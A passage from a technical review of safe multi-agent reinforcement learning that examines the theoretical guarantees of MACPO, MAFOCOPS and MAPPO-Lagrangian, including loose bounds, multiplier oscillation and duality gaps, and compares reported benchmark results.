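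If the agent's estimated cost is within its limit, the approximate problem always has a solution, because $x = 0$ satisfies every condition. An agent that is over its limit may have none. In the two-parameter example, an agent that is 0.05 over can still take the step (−0.05, 0.087), which removes the predicted excess and raises the predicted reward by 0.037. An agent that is 0.15 over cannot get back within its limit, because no step of length 0.1 lowers the cost by more than 0.1. MACPO then takes a recovery step, which lowers the cost as fast as the KL limit allows:

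$$x = -\alpha \sqrt{\frac{2\delta}{b^\top H^{-1} b}}\; H^{-1} b .$$

The line search sets $\alpha$, a fraction no larger than 1. In the example, the full step is (−0.1, 0). It lowers the predicted cost by 0.1, leaving the agent 0.05 over its limit, and lowers the predicted reward by 0.1.

Theorem 4.4 does not cover recovery steps, but Gu and colleagues argue that a feasible policy is easy to recover because each update is small. However, small updates also make recovery slow when the violation is large. Gu and colleagues give the recovery formula only for agents with one cost, and the step works only if the agent can lower its own cost. In the aisle example, robot 2 causes almost all of robot 1's cost, so robot 1's recovery step can reduce that cost by at most 0.0005 by choosing the lower-cost route.

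*ACPO* (2023), a single-agent algorithm for tasks scored on long-run averages, handles the failure differently. It derives the same cost-reducing step, then adds the reward gradient to it. *Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization* (2025) describes a line search for ACPO with a fixed number of tries. If they all fail, the agent keeps its old policy. This avoids a bad step, but an agent that was already over its limit stays over it for another round.

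### The certified step and the step taken

The bound behind Theorem 4.4 adds $\nu D$ to an agent's cost for every agent's KL divergence $D$, including its own. With Gu and colleagues' setting of $\gamma = 0.99$ and an illustrative largest cost advantage of 1, $\nu$ is 39,600.

An advantage of 1 is modest, since it means that an action adds one unsafe step to the expected future. At the KL limit of 0.0065, the allowance for error is 39,600 × 0.0065 ≈ 257 for each agent. When a step costs either 0 or 1, the discounted total cannot exceed 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100, even if every step is unsafe. The bound is therefore above the worst possible cost even with one agent, and each further agent adds another 257. The allowance could be even larger, because the bound uses the largest divergence over all states, while the KL limit applies to the average.

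The next table compares the two for Gu and colleagues' tasks, assuming two agents, a largest cost advantage of 1 and a current cost of zero, which leaves the whole limit as slack. The third column gives the total KL divergence that the bound would certify for both agents, and the fourth gives the total that the algorithm permits.

| Simulated task | Cost limit | Certified KL | Permitted KL | Permitted ÷ certified |
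|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 0.2 | 0.000005 | 0.013 | about 2,570 |
| ManyAgent Ant | 1 | 0.000025 | 0.013 | about 515 |
| HalfCheetah | 5 | 0.00013 | 0.013 | about 103 |
| Two-arm peg-in-hole | 30 | 0.00076 | 0.002 | about 2.6 |

On the Ant task, the certified total would let each of the two agents change a probability of 0.5 by about 0.001, while the permitted total allows a change of about 0.057. The bound would certify the larger change only if the largest cost advantage were below 0.0004. The permitted total is closest to the certified one on the peg-in-hole task, because that task has a loose cost limit and a smaller KL limit. But with 14 agents, one of the other arrangements that Gu and colleagues describe, the permitted total would be about 18 times the certified one.

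The reward guarantee has the same problem. In the most favourable case for a largest reward advantage of 1, an agent faces a 50–50 choice in every state, and one action always has an advantage of +1 and the other −1. Raising the probability of the better action by $h$ increases the surrogate by $200h$, and the penalty is about $79{,}200h^2$. The surrogate gain minus the penalty is largest at $h \approx 0.0013$. At the practical step of 0.057, the predicted gain is about 11 and the penalty is 257, so the bound only rules out a fall in reward of more than about 246.

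The corrected cost bound is no tighter, because the largest joint-action cost advantage is at least as large as the largest own-action cost advantage. At these settings, the bounds guarantee nothing about MACPO's updates, so any safety it achieves must come from the approximate constraints, the line search and repeated correction.

### What else departs from the theory

When a MACPO agent estimates its reward gradient, it reweights the recorded advantages by its predecessors' new policies, as in HATRPO. It does not do this for the cost gradient, and it measures its current cost under the old joint policy. At the crossing, two robots each go with probability 0.5, which gives an expected cost of 0.25, and the cost limit is 0.3. A KL limit of 0.0065 lets each robot raise its probability to about 0.557. Each predicts a cost of 0.278, which is within the limit, but the true cost is 0.557 × 0.557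 ≈ 0.310. If the second robot had used the first one's new policy in its cost estimate, it would have stopped at a probability of about 0.539.

Gu and colleagues' test tasks also fall outside their model, which assumes that an agent's cost depends only on the state and its own action. In the Ant tasks, the cost at step $t$ depends on the position of the robot's torso at step $t+1$. All the agents that control its legs affect that position, so they in effect share one cost, and each can use up the same slack.

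The proof also assumes exact advantages, whereas MACPO estimates them with neural networks called critics. One critic predicts the team's reward value, and each agent has further critics for its costs. The algorithm combines their predictions with recorded rewards and costs using generalized advantage estimation. If a critic underestimates the cost of an action, the agent will overestimate how far it can change its policy within its cost limit, and the line search will rely on the same estimate.

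Rare accidents make the estimates especially unreliable. For the simulated walking and running robots, Gu and colleagues list 16 parallel simulations, episodes of 1,000 steps and batches of 16,000 steps, so each batch holds 16 full episodes. Suppose a policy has an accident in 15% of episodes, with a discounted cost of 2 each time. Its expected cost is 0.3, above the Ant limit of 0.2. But about 28% of batches would contain at most one accident, and the average cost in those batches would be at most 0.125. An algorithm that relied on the batch average would then treat an infeasible policy as feasible and keep increasing the reward.

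The proof lets each policy depend on the full state, but MACPO's policy networks receive only the agent's local observation. If the state determines what an agent observes and the agent has no memory, its policy is still a function of the state, but it must have the same action distribution in all states that give the same observation. The reward proof still works if all quantities are exact, because the advantages can be computed from the full state and the agent can always keep its old policy.

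The agent can no longer respond differently in states that look the same to it. Suppose another vehicle blocks a crossing half the time, and a robot that crosses while it is blocked has a collision with a cost of 1. The robot's cost limit is 0.1. If the robot can see the vehicle, it can always cross when the way is clear and cross 20% of the time when it is blocked, which is 60% of the time overall. If it can't see the vehicle, it has to use the same probability in both cases and can cross only 20% of the time.

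Memory helps an agent that sees only part of the state, but it complicates the proof. *Safe Entropic Agents under Team Constraints* (Aydeniz, Marchesini and colleagues, 2025) notes that when the full-state assumption fails, researchers assume that recurrent policies, which retain information about earlier observations, can overcome the problem. But two robots that both remember a blocked aisle may act in a correlated way even when the current state no longer shows the blockage. Line (2) of the reward proof requires their choices to be independent given the state, and in this case they are not. Including the robots' memories in the state would restore the independence, but the critics would then need those memories as inputs. *Scalable Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent System* (Du, Gou and Cai, 2025) instead develops a constrained joint update for local observations and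 lets agents combine what they see through a message-passing network.

Zheng and colleagues note in *SafeDiSTL* that "practical neural-policy updates do not guarantee constraint satisfaction on every trajectory". This caveat could be stronger, because the updates do not guarantee that average costs satisfy the constraints either.

### A first-order alternative

Zhao and colleagues developed multi-agent first-order constrained optimization in policy space (MAFOCOPS) to avoid MACPO's matrix calculations and recovery steps. They write that MACPO's update "often becomes infeasible", and that the recovery steps sometimes force it to backtrack and waste samples. They blame errors from the Taylor approximations and the conjugate gradient method. Yaodong Yang is an author of both papers, so the criticism comes partly from one of MACPO's own developers.

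MAFOCOPS starts from the same problem as the practical MACPO, with the same own-action cost surrogate and average KL limit. It first ignores the network and asks which policy would be best if the agent could choose its action probabilities freely in each state. That target policy has a closed form. For agent $m$ with one cost,

$$\pi^{*}(a \mid s) = \frac{\pi^m_k(a \mid s)}{Z(s)} \exp\Big\{\frac{1}{\lambda}\big(\eta(s,a) - \mu A^m_{\pi_k}(s,a)\big)\Big\} .$$

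Here $\eta$ is the agent's share of the reward advantage, averaged over its predecessors' new policies, and $A^m_{\pi_k}$ is the cost advantage of the agent's own action. $Z(s)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. The multiplier $\mu$ again sets how heavily cost counts against reward, and $\lambda$ controls how far the target moves from the old policy.

For the first robot to update at the crossing, going has a reward advantage of +0.5 and a cost advantage of +0.25, and waiting has the opposite values. With $\lambda = 2$, the target probability of going rises from 0.5 to 0.62 when $\mu = 0$ and to 0.56 when $\mu = 1$. At $\mu = 2$ the cost penalty cancels the reward advantage, so the robot keeps its old policy, and at $\mu = 3$ the probability falls to 0.44.

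The network may be unable to represent this target, so the second step projects the target onto the policies the network can represent. MAFOCOPS uses gradient descent to reduce the KL divergence between the network's policy and the target, averaged over the recorded states. This needs only first derivatives, so it avoids the matrix $H$ and conjugate gradients. The algorithm leaves out any sampled state in which the policy has already moved further than $\delta$, and stops early when the average divergence exceeds $\delta$. Leaving out those states limits the policy change in individual states to some extent, but only for states in the batch.

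Finding the exact multipliers would require $Z(s)$ for many states, which is expensive when there are many possible actions. Zhao and colleagues therefore keep $\lambda$ fixed at a value that they choose by trial, and adjust $\mu$ by a simple rule:

$$\mu \leftarrow \mu - \alpha\,\big(c^m - J^m(\pi_k)\big), \qquad \text{kept between } 0 \text{ and } \mu_{\max}.$$

Here $\alpha$ is a step size. The Lagrange multiplier rises when the old policy was over its limit and falls when it was within it. The exact derivative has another term, the predicted change in cost under the target policy. Zhao and colleagues set it to zero because the target is close to the old policy, and report that this works well in practice. But without that term, the rule ignores how the update will change the cost. An agent that is 0.001 under its limit and has a multiplier of zero updates as if it had no limit, even if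 its surrogate predicts a violation. MACPO's linear constraint would have shortened or redirected the step.

Zhao and colleagues derive MAFOCOPS's approximate worst-case bound on violations from MACPO's cost lemma, so the bound also neglects teammates' effects. The single-agent version has the same bound as CPO, according to OmniSafe's *First Order Constrained Optimization in Policy Space*. With $\gamma = 0.99$, $\delta = 0.0065$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, that bound allows a cost about 11 above the limit, on tasks where Gu and colleagues set limits between 0.2 and 5. The bound applies to the target policy with exact multipliers, but the agents run a projected policy with approximate ones.

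Zhao and colleagues' first-order method removes the errors from the matrix calculations, but it makes approximations of its own, despite their claim that it eliminates the approximation error. They state that these approximations are accurate only near the old policy, which is why they need the checks on $\delta$.

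## What does MAPPO-Lagrangian guarantee?

Gu and colleagues prove no theorem about MAPPO-Lagrangian, which they offer as a simpler method than MACPO because it needs no matrix of second derivatives. It starts from the same simplified problem as the neural-network version of MACPO, but it penalizes each agent's predicted cost instead of restricting the agent to policies whose predicted cost is within the limit. The penalty's weight is adjustable, a Lagrange multiplier like the one in MAFOCOPS. MAPPO-Lagrangian is also further from Algorithm 1 than MACPO, whose line search at least rejects steps with too high an estimated cost.

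### Turning a limit into a price

Suppose we want to maximize $f(x)$ subject to $g(x) \le 0$. An equivalent problem is

$$\max_x \min_{\mu \ge 0}\; f(x) - \mu\, g(x).$$

Suppose an opponent sees $x$ and then picks $\mu \ge 0$ to make the result as low as possible. If $x$ breaks the limit, $g(x)$ is positive, and the opponent can push the result towards minus infinity by raising $\mu$. If $x$ meets the limit, the opponent can do no better than $\mu = 0$, which leaves $f(x)$. The best choice is therefore the $x$ within the limit that has the highest $f(x)$.

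Gu and colleagues apply this to agent $m$'s update, with one multiplier $\mu_j$ for each of its costs:

$$\min_{\mu \ge 0} \max_{\pi^m}\; G^m_k(\pi^m) - \sum_j \mu_j \big(J^m_j(\pi_k) + S^m_j(\pi^m) - c^m_j\big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \bar D^m \le \delta .$$

The two formulas take the minimum and the maximum in opposite orders. In the first, the Lagrange multiplier is chosen after $x$, and in the second, the policy is chosen after the multiplier. The two values are equal only if the problem has no duality gap, which we cannot assume for teams.

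Next, Gu and colleagues replace the KL limit with PPO's clipping rule. Let $r$ be the ratio of an action's new probability to its old one, and define the penalized advantage

$$\tilde M = M - \sum_j \mu_j A^m_j ,$$

where $M$ is the joint reward advantage, reweighted for the predecessors' new policies, and $A^m_j$ is the own-action cost advantage. For each recorded action, the agent maximizes the smaller of $r\tilde M$ and $\mathrm{clip}(r)\,\tilde M$, where the clip keeps the ratio between 0.8 and 1.2. If $\tilde M$ is positive, the agent gains by making the action up to 20% more likely and gains nothing beyond that. This removes an incentive without setting a barrier. A network uses the same parameters in every state, so a step that suits one state can push the ratio in another well past 1.2.

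### A mismatch between the pseudocode and the settings

The agents gather data and take turns as in MACPO. According to the pseudocode, each agent first sets its multipliers to zero and computes $\tilde M$. It then makes five passes over the data. In each pass it takes one gradient step on its policy and one on each multiplier:

$$\mu_j \leftarrow \max\Big(0,\; \mu_j + \alpha\Big[(1-\gamma)\, d_j + \sum_t r_t\, A^m_j(s_t, a_t)\Big]\Big).$$

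Here $d_j$ is the estimated excess over the limit, and the sum over an episode estimates how much the agent's new policy has changed its cost. The algorithm averages the bracketed expression over episodes and uses a step size $\alpha$ of 0.001.

Taken literally, these steps reduce to HAPPO, which ignores costs. The agent computes $\tilde M$ once, before the five passes, when every multiplier is zero. The multipliers may grow during the passes, but they no longer affect the policy, and the next round sets them back to zero. Gu and colleagues report that MAPPO-Lagrangian lowered costs where HAPPO did not, so they cannot have run the procedure as printed.

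Correcting this by recomputing $\tilde M$ in every pass would still leave the penalty weak. Suppose an agent's cost is 10 over its limit, and the actions of its new policy have an average cost advantage of 0.01 per step, which adds up to 10 over an episode of 1,000 steps. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the first term in the bracket is 0.1 and the second is 10, so each pass adds about 0.01 to the multiplier. In the fifth pass the multiplier is about 0.04, and the agent still favours an action with a reward advantage of 1 unless its cost advantage exceeds 25. The existing violation contributes only about a hundredth of each increase, because the formula scales the violation down to a single step but sums the predicted change over the whole episode.

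The table of settings lists a "Lagrangian coef" of 0.78, which fits neither version. The most likely explanation is that the multiplier starts at 0.78 and carries over from one round to the next, as in most Lagrangian methods. The paper doesn't confirm this, and Gu and colleagues give no starting value in their code's README.

### Why the penalty comes late

A multiplier that carries over still rises only after a violation. The crossing example shows this without estimation error. Suppose robot A always goes and robot B goes with probability $p$. The team's expected reward is $1 + p$, each robot's expected cost is $p$, and the limit is 0.3, so the best choice is $p = 0.3$. With a multiplier $\mu$ on its cost, B's objective rises by $1 - \mu$ per unit increase in $p$, so at $\mu = 1$ the objective does not depend on $p$.

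B starts at $p = 0.1$, and the multiplier $\mu$ starts at zero. In each round, B changes $p$ by $0.2(1-\mu)$, keeping it between 0 and 1, and then $\mu$ changes by $0.5(p - 0.3)$ without going below zero.

| Round | B's probability of going (expected cost) | Multiplier after the round |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| 4 | 0.82 | 0.55 |
| 6 | 0.94 | 1.18 |
| 8 | 0.81 | 1.73 |
| 10 | 0.48 | 2.00 |
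| 13 | 0 | 1.73 |
| 18 | 0 | 0.98 |
| 23 | 0.27 | 0.52 |
| 28 | 0.60 | 1.03 |
| 33 | 0.32 | 1.48 |
| 38 | 0 | 0.95 |

B's cost is over the limit from round 2 to round 10 and peaks at more than three times the limit. The multiplier is zero until B exceeds the limit, and B keeps raising $p$ until the multiplier passes 1. The multiplier then keeps rising while the cost is above 0.3, so it overshoots too, and B stops going altogether. The expected reward falls from 1.94 in round 6 to 1.00 in round 13. The method therefore violates both guarantees, monotonic improvement and feasibility at every step.

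In this example, B's probability keeps swinging between 0 and about 0.6 indefinitely. Reducing both step sizes in the same proportion slows the swings but doesn't shrink them. The cost averages 0.3 over a full cycle, because the multiplier can return to its earlier value only if the excesses and shortfalls cancel. The average policy therefore meets the limit, while about half of the individual policies break it. Oscillations can fade in tasks where each extra unit of risk adds less reward than the last, but the first overshoot may still occur. Achiam and colleagues' four-legged robot showed the same lag.

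The multiplier's starting value matters a great deal at a step size of 0.001. If B always goes, its cost is 0.7 over the limit, so each update adds 0.0007 to the multiplier. Reaching 1 takes about 1,430 updates from 0, but about 310 from 0.78. A higher start reduces reward in tasks that turn out to be harmless. OmniSafe's *Lagrangian Methods*, a guide to a library of safe-learning algorithms, describes this trade-off. A large starting value or step size can leave the agent with little reward, and smaller ones may let it violate the constraints.

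If an agent solved its min-max problem exactly in every round, the Lagrange multiplier would respond to the candidate policy's predicted cost, and the agent would never adopt a policy that it predicted to be over the limit. Gu and colleagues suggest taking more gradient steps to get closer to an exact solution. In the calculation above, each pass added 0.01 to the multiplier, so reaching 1 would take about 100 passes over the same batch. Even an exact solution would be subject to the surrogate's errors.

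A multiplier cannot restrain an agent that has no cost of its own, such as robot 2 in the aisle example. Robot 1's multiplier would rise each round while robot 2 kept crossing, because the multiplier applies only to the own-action cost advantage. Like Lemma 4.3, it misses robot 2's effect on robot 1's cost.

### "Soft" safety and the claim in the abstract

Gu and colleagues claim in their abstract and README that both MACPO and MAPPO-Lagrangian have theoretical guarantees of monotonic improvement and constraint satisfaction at every iteration. In their experimental section, however, they contrast MACPO's hard constraints with MAPPO-Lagrangian's "rather *soft* safety awareness" and concede that five gradient steps can be too few early in training. They also report that MAPPO-Lagrangian quickly stabilized and then stayed in the safe region on their test tasks.

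MAPPO-Lagrangian's constraints are accurately described as soft. *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning*, which has the same first author as the MAPPO-Lagrangian paper, cautions that one earlier single-agent method with learned multipliers may not guarantee safety during training, and that the solutions Lagrangian methods aim for may be unstable.

HAPPO's reward guarantee doesn't apply to MAPPO-Lagrangian either. Zhong and colleagues' proof for HAPPO requires all agents to split one joint advantage. In MAPPO-Lagrangian, each agent subtracts its own costs, weighted by its own Lagrange multipliers, so the agents no longer share an objective. Even if they did, the proof would only cover reward minus weighted cost with fixed multipliers, and the multipliers change during training.

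### Can a multiplier find the best policy at all?

Even with exact data and unlimited time, a multiplier method could fail to find the best policy that meets the limits. The duality gap is the difference between the optimal value of the Lagrangian when the multipliers are chosen first and its optimal value when the policy is chosen first. The gap is never negative. If it is positive, the method cannot settle at the best feasible policy, because for any multipliers, either another policy has a higher Lagrangian value, or a limit that the best feasible policy meets with room to spare has a positive multiplier, which the update rule then lowers.

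With a single agent, there is no duality gap under mild conditions. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (2019) proves this for general classes of policies. The usual requirement, called Slater's condition, is that some policy meets every limit with room to spare. A policy can be described by the discounted share of time it spends on each combination of state and action, and reward and cost are linear in these shares. Any weighted average of two policies' shares is also achieved by some policy, so the set of possible shares is convex. The gap vanishes because, with linearity and convexity, a standard minimax theorem lets us swap the order of maximizing over policies and minimizing over multipliers.

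Agents that act independently may be unable to reproduce the average of two team policies. Averaging "both always choose 0" with "both always choose 1" gives a team that chooses 0 together half the time and 1 together the other half, but two independent agents that each choose 0 with probability 0.5 match only half the time. In *On the Duality Gap of Constrained Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Chen, Huang and Zhou (2024) show that independence adds quadratic equations to what would otherwise be a linear program. They know of no polynomial-time algorithm for problems of this kind. The difficulty comes from combining constraints with multiple independent agents, because the problems of a constrained single agent and an unconstrained team can each be solved in polynomial time.

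Their example has two agents, two actions and a single state, with $\gamma = 0.5$. The team earns 1 at each step where the agents choose the same action. One safety score counts the steps where both choose 0, and another counts the steps where both choose 1. The discounted total of each score must be at least 0.125. These minimums are equivalent to upper limits on costs. The last two rows below are additions to their example.

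| Joint policy | Total reward | First score | Second score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both always choose 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Both always choose 1 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Each independently chooses 0 with probability 0.25 | 1.25 | 0.125 | 1.125 |
| Both follow one shared coin toss in each step | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Both alternate, starting with 0 | 2 | 1.33 | 0.67 |

The third row shows the best value that independent agents can reach with a fixed policy for the state. The dual value, for which the multipliers are chosen before the policy, is 2, so the duality gap is 0.75. With the multipliers fixed, the team maximizes a single combined reward, which an unconstrained team can always do without randomizing. It chooses 0 every time if the first score has the larger multiplier and 1 every time if the second does, but neither policy meets both minimums.

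The multiplier method therefore alternates between the first two rows. When both agents choose 0, the second score is too low, and its multiplier rises above the first score's multiplier. Both agents then switch to 1, which makes the first score too low. Chen and colleagues prove that every policy the method produces here is infeasible, even when the agents optimize exactly for each setting of the multipliers, and they observed the alternation in a simulation.

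Chen and colleagues also prove that a gap exists exactly when every optimal joint policy requires the agents to correlate their choices. The gap is therefore what the team loses by having no shared coin. A shared clock would also close the gap in this example, as the last row shows, but they consider only policies that depend on the current state. If the example had a single decision and the same minimums, a clock wouldn't help, and the gap would be about 0.46. The crossing has no gap, because even a team with a shared coin could earn no more than 1.3 there. B's cycling shows that a multiplier can fail to settle even when there is no gap.

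Chen and colleagues also claim that, in general, the average shortfall in reward after $T$ rounds is at most proportional to $1/\sqrt{T}$, and the average violation is at most a similar amount plus a term proportional to the gap. The bound on violations looks too optimistic, because their own example exceeds it. If each agent chooses 0 half the time, both scores are 0.5, which leaves a margin of 0.375. With that margin, their formula limits the long-run violation to $2 \times 0.75 / 14.7 \approx 0.10$, but every policy in the run misses one minimum by 0.125. The proof requires one fixed set of comparison multipliers but uses a different set in each round, depending on which minimum that round misses. The proof does support a bound on the scores averaged over rounds, where a surplus in one round offsets a shortfall in another.

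How much the duality gap affects MAPPO-Lagrangian depends on whether its multipliers carry over between rounds. If they restart in every round, each agent solves its own problem while its teammates' policies stay fixed. For an agent that can set its probabilities freely in each state, that problem has no gap, as long as some policy in the trust region is strictly within the limits. Gu and colleagues can then safely swap the minimum and maximum. The method still fails in the example, because once both agents always choose 0, neither can raise the second score by changing alone. If the multipliers carry over, they apply to the whole team's problem, which does have the gap. Chen and colleagues count Gu and colleagues' 2021 preprint among the primal-dual approaches, which alternate between updating the policy and updating the multipliers.

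### Alternatives and later results

Chen and colleagues propose a method without multipliers. In each round, the agents improve the reward if every score is within a tolerance of its required level, and otherwise improve a score that is too low. In simulations of the example, the method settled near the best independent policy and was feasible after about 2,500 iterations. They then changed the example so that only "both choose 0" earns a reward, with a single score that counts matching choices and must reach 1.8. The multiplier method solves this version in one round, but the new method never reaches a feasible policy if the agents' probabilities of choosing 0 initially add up to 1. The new method's error depends on how far the joint advantage is from a sum of individual advantages, so it suits teams whose members' contributions are nearly additive.

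An earlier paper, *Cooperative Multi-Agent Constrained POMDPs* (2023), appears to rule out the gap. It claims strong duality, meaning a gap of zero, for teams whose members see only part of the state. Its policies depend on each agent's history, from which the agent can work out the time step. That would close the gap in Chen and colleagues' example, but not in the single-decision version, where the agents have no history. In that version, strong duality can hold only if the agents share a source of randomness.

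Later work on multipliers has not removed the problem. *A Distributed Primal-Dual Method for Constrained Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning with General Parameterization* (2024) accepts that the duality gap can be positive and persists when policies have a limited number of parameters, and it analyses the gap's size at the point where the algorithm converges. *Coordination Graphs for Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that the average of the agents' multipliers converges to the optimal multipliers under Slater's condition. This argument relies on the agents' multipliers staying close together because the agents start identically and face similar collision costs. Even exact convergence to the optimal multipliers would not make a team safe. In Chen and colleagues' example, both optimal multipliers are zero, and the agents then ignore the minimums.

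In *Provably Learning Nash Policies in Constrained Markov Potential Games*, Alatur, Ramponi and colleagues (2024) avoid using Lagrange multipliers on the team's problem. According to Chen and colleagues, Alatur's group had found a similar positive duality gap in a related class of games. Their algorithm solves a constrained single-agent problem for each agent, then adopts the change that gives the largest improvement. They prove that it converges to a Nash equilibrium in tasks with a finite number of states and steps, and that it can explore safely while learning. As with the equilibrium reached by Kuba and colleagues' sequential updates, this one may be much worse than the best joint policy.

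## How often are the promises kept in experiments?

At the settings that Gu and colleagues used, the theoretical bounds exceed the worst possible cost, so only test runs can provide assurance about MACPO and MAPPO-Lagrangian. A run can show whether training ends with an average cost within the limit, whether every policy along the way stayed within it, and whether the reward ever fell between updates. Theorem 4.4 covers all three, but most published results cover only the final cost.

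Four groups have reported results for the two algorithms. Gu and colleagues tested them when introducing them, and Zhao and colleagues compared them with MAFOCOPS. Patel and Truong (2026), in *Co2PO*, and Zheng and colleagues used them as baselines for their own new methods.

| Study | Final average cost | Cost during training | Falls in reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gu and colleagues | Curves and a written summary | Curves, some starting above the limit | Curves only |
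| Zhao and colleagues | Curves and a written summary | Curves for the median run | Curves, with a comment on one sudden fall |
| Patel and Truong | A number for each task | Highest average cost at any checkpoint | Best and final reward |
| Zheng and colleagues | Share of episodes without a violation | Not reported | Not reported |

### A benchmark in which the agents are limbs

Gu and colleagues tested on Safe Multi-Agent MuJoCo, which they built by adding obstacles and costs to an earlier benchmark, Multi-Agent MuJoCo. The earlier benchmark runs in the MuJoCo physics simulator and divides the joints of one simulated robot among several agents. The safe version keeps its robots, physics and rewards. In the 4x2 Ant task, four agents each control two joints of a four-legged robot, while in 2x4 Ant, two agents control four joints each.

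The Ant robots run along a corridor between two walls, which are 10 metres apart for Ant and 9 metres apart for ManyAgent Ant. Each step costs 1 if the robot's torso comes within 1.8 metres of a wall or if the robot topples over:

$$c_t = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } 0.2 \le z_{t+1} \le 1.0 \text{ and } |x_{t+1} - x_{\text{wall}}| \ge 1.8, \\ 1 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

Here $z$ is the height of the torso and $x$ its position relative to the walls. (Zhao and colleagues' version of the formula swaps the 0 and the 1, but their description in words agrees with the version here.) The HalfCheetah robot shares its corridor with a moving obstacle, and each step within 9 metres of the obstacle incurs a cost of 1. A companion benchmark, Safe Multi-Agent Robosuite, uses simulated robot arms. In its lifting and stacking tasks, for instance, a gripper that comes within 2 centimetres of the table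 incurs a cost of 1.

Because these costs depend on the next state, they do not fit the theory's assumption that an agent's cost depends only on the current state and its own action. The designer can remove this mismatch by charging each cost one step later, as a cost of the state the robot is then in. Every agent's cost then depends on the state alone, and the discounted total changes only by a factor of $\gamma$ and a fixed cost for the starting state. But the benchmark still breaks Lemma 4.3's unstated assumption. The lemma leaves out teammates' influence on the next state, and when costs are charged this way, agents influence cost only through the next state.

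### The original results

Gu and colleagues trained on nine Safe Multi-Agent MuJoCo tasks with two to six agents, using five random seeds (training runs that differ only in their random numbers). They set the cost limit at 0.2 for Ant, 1 for ManyAgent Ant and 5 for HalfCheetah. Their baselines, which do not account for cost, were MAPPO, HAPPO and independent PPO (IPPO), in which each agent learns separately.

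The results are shown as curves. According to the captions, MACPO and MAPPO-Lagrangian "consistently achieve zero costs" on all nine tasks and have almost zero costs on a peg-in-hole task with two robot arms. The three baselines broke the limits by a wide margin. On an additional set of ManyAgent Ant tasks with a limit of 10, MACPO and MAPPO-Lagrangian were again the only algorithms that learned to stay within the limit.

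The promise of safety at every iteration could not have held in these runs, because Gu and colleagues allowed the agents to start with unsafe policies. They report that both algorithms "quickly learn to satisfy safety constraints" and then stay within them. Theorem 4.4 does not cover this ability to recover, which is arguably more useful to designers than the theorem, since few of them have a safe policy to start from.

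A cost near zero satisfies both a limit of 0.2 and a limit of 5. The runs therefore show that the robots learned to stay away from the hazards, but not whether either algorithm can hold a cost at a chosen level when extra risk brings extra reward. The limits may also be looser than they look. If the limit of 5 applies to the discounted total, as it does in the theory, a HalfCheetah can stay clear of the obstacle for 300 steps, spend the remaining 700 steps of the episode beside it, and still meet the limit with a cost of 4.9.

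MACPO and MAPPO-Lagrangian gave up some reward for safety. Neither earned more reward than HAPPO on any task, although both often earned more than IPPO, and MAPPO-Lagrangian earned more than MAPPO on the Ant tasks. MAPPO-Lagrangian generally earned more than MACPO.

### The comparison with MAFOCOPS

Zhao and colleagues used the same three kinds of robot in 13 tasks with two to eight agents, and trained for 10 million steps with five seeds. They chose much looser limits, setting each at half the cost that standard algorithms that ignore cost reached after a million steps. The limit was 50 on most Ant tasks, 30 on HalfCheetah and 25 or 80 on ManyAgent Ant. If both groups measured cost the same way, the Ant limit was 250 times as high as in the original experiments.

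They report that all three safe algorithms met the limits on these tasks and that MAFOCOPS performed best overall. For four tasks, they also give MAFOCOPS's final results as fractions of HAPPO's.

| Task | Agents | Limit | Reward, relative to HAPPO | Cost, relative to HAPPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 2 | 50 | 0.96 | 0.09 |
| HalfCheetah | 2 | 30 | 0.67 | 0.05 |
| ManyAgent Ant, 2x3 | 2 | 25 | 0.95 | 0.09 |
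| ManyAgent Ant, 2x4 | 2 | 80 | 0.80 | 0.17 |

These figures come from the settings that Zhao and colleagues chose after trying several on the same tasks. Their choice of $\lambda$, the parameter that controls how far the target policy moves, gave the lowest average cost of the five values they tried. Cost varied more with $\lambda$ than reward did. On the last task in the table, cost ranged from 8% to 27% of HAPPO's, and reward from 78% to 88%.

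They also allowed MAFOCOPS a larger KL limit than MACPO, 0.0125 compared with 0.008, which may account for some of its faster learning. MAPPO-Lagrangian's results depended heavily on its penalty coefficient, so they set a different coefficient for each kind of task. Even so, it usually behaved much like MAPPO, which ignores cost. MACPO's reward fell behind as the number of agents grew, most clearly on ManyAgent Ant with six agents. MACPO's training also slowed from 231 simulated steps per second with two agents on an Ant task to 73 with eight, while MAFOCOPS slowed from 322 to 115.

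Two further tasks use pairs of simulated robot hands that pass or rotate objects, with a cost whenever one finger moves too far. Zhao and colleagues report that MAPPO-Lagrangian became safe only after a delay. They conclude that an upper bound on violations matters, since MACPO and MAFOCOPS have one and MAPPO-Lagrangian does not. But those bounds are too loose to rule out large violations, so the delay more likely comes from MAPPO-Lagrangian's multiplier, which grows only after a violation.

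### Numbers from an independent study

Patel and Truong report the most detailed figures. Their algorithm, Co2PO, lets agents write short messages to a shared memory when a learned model predicts danger. They compared it with baselines from SafePO, a library of safe-learning algorithms built on the Safety-Gymnasium benchmark. Each algorithm trained for 3 million steps with three seeds and a cost limit of 25 per episode. In four velocity tasks, the agents control parts of one robot, and in three MultiGoal tasks, several Ant robots move through a shared space with hazards. The table gives the final average cost, with the highest average cost at any checkpoint in brackets, and the final reward.

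| Task | Agents | MACPO cost | MACPO reward | MAPPO-Lagrangian cost | MAPPO-Lagrangian reward | HAPPO cost | HAPPO reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah velocity, 2x3 | 2 | 0.48 (0) | 657 | 1.10 (3) | 1,882 | 532 | 2,878 |
| Ant velocity, 2x4 | 2 | 0.53 (1) | 378 | 1.39 (3) | 1,038 | 428 | 2,041 |
| Ant velocity, 4x2 | 4 | 1.47 (2) | 459 | 1.47 (4) | 1,253 | 445 | 1,966 |
| HalfCheetah velocity, 6x1 | 6 | 25.29 (27) | 1,159 | 2.19 (4) | 1,754 | 740 | 3,249 |
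| Ant MultiGoal-0 | two or more | 0 (0) | 0.14 | 0 (0) | 6.08 | 0 | 10 |
| Ant MultiGoal-1 | two or more | 76.46 (121) | −0.12 | 56.30 (116) | 1.93 | 47.38 | 8.84 |
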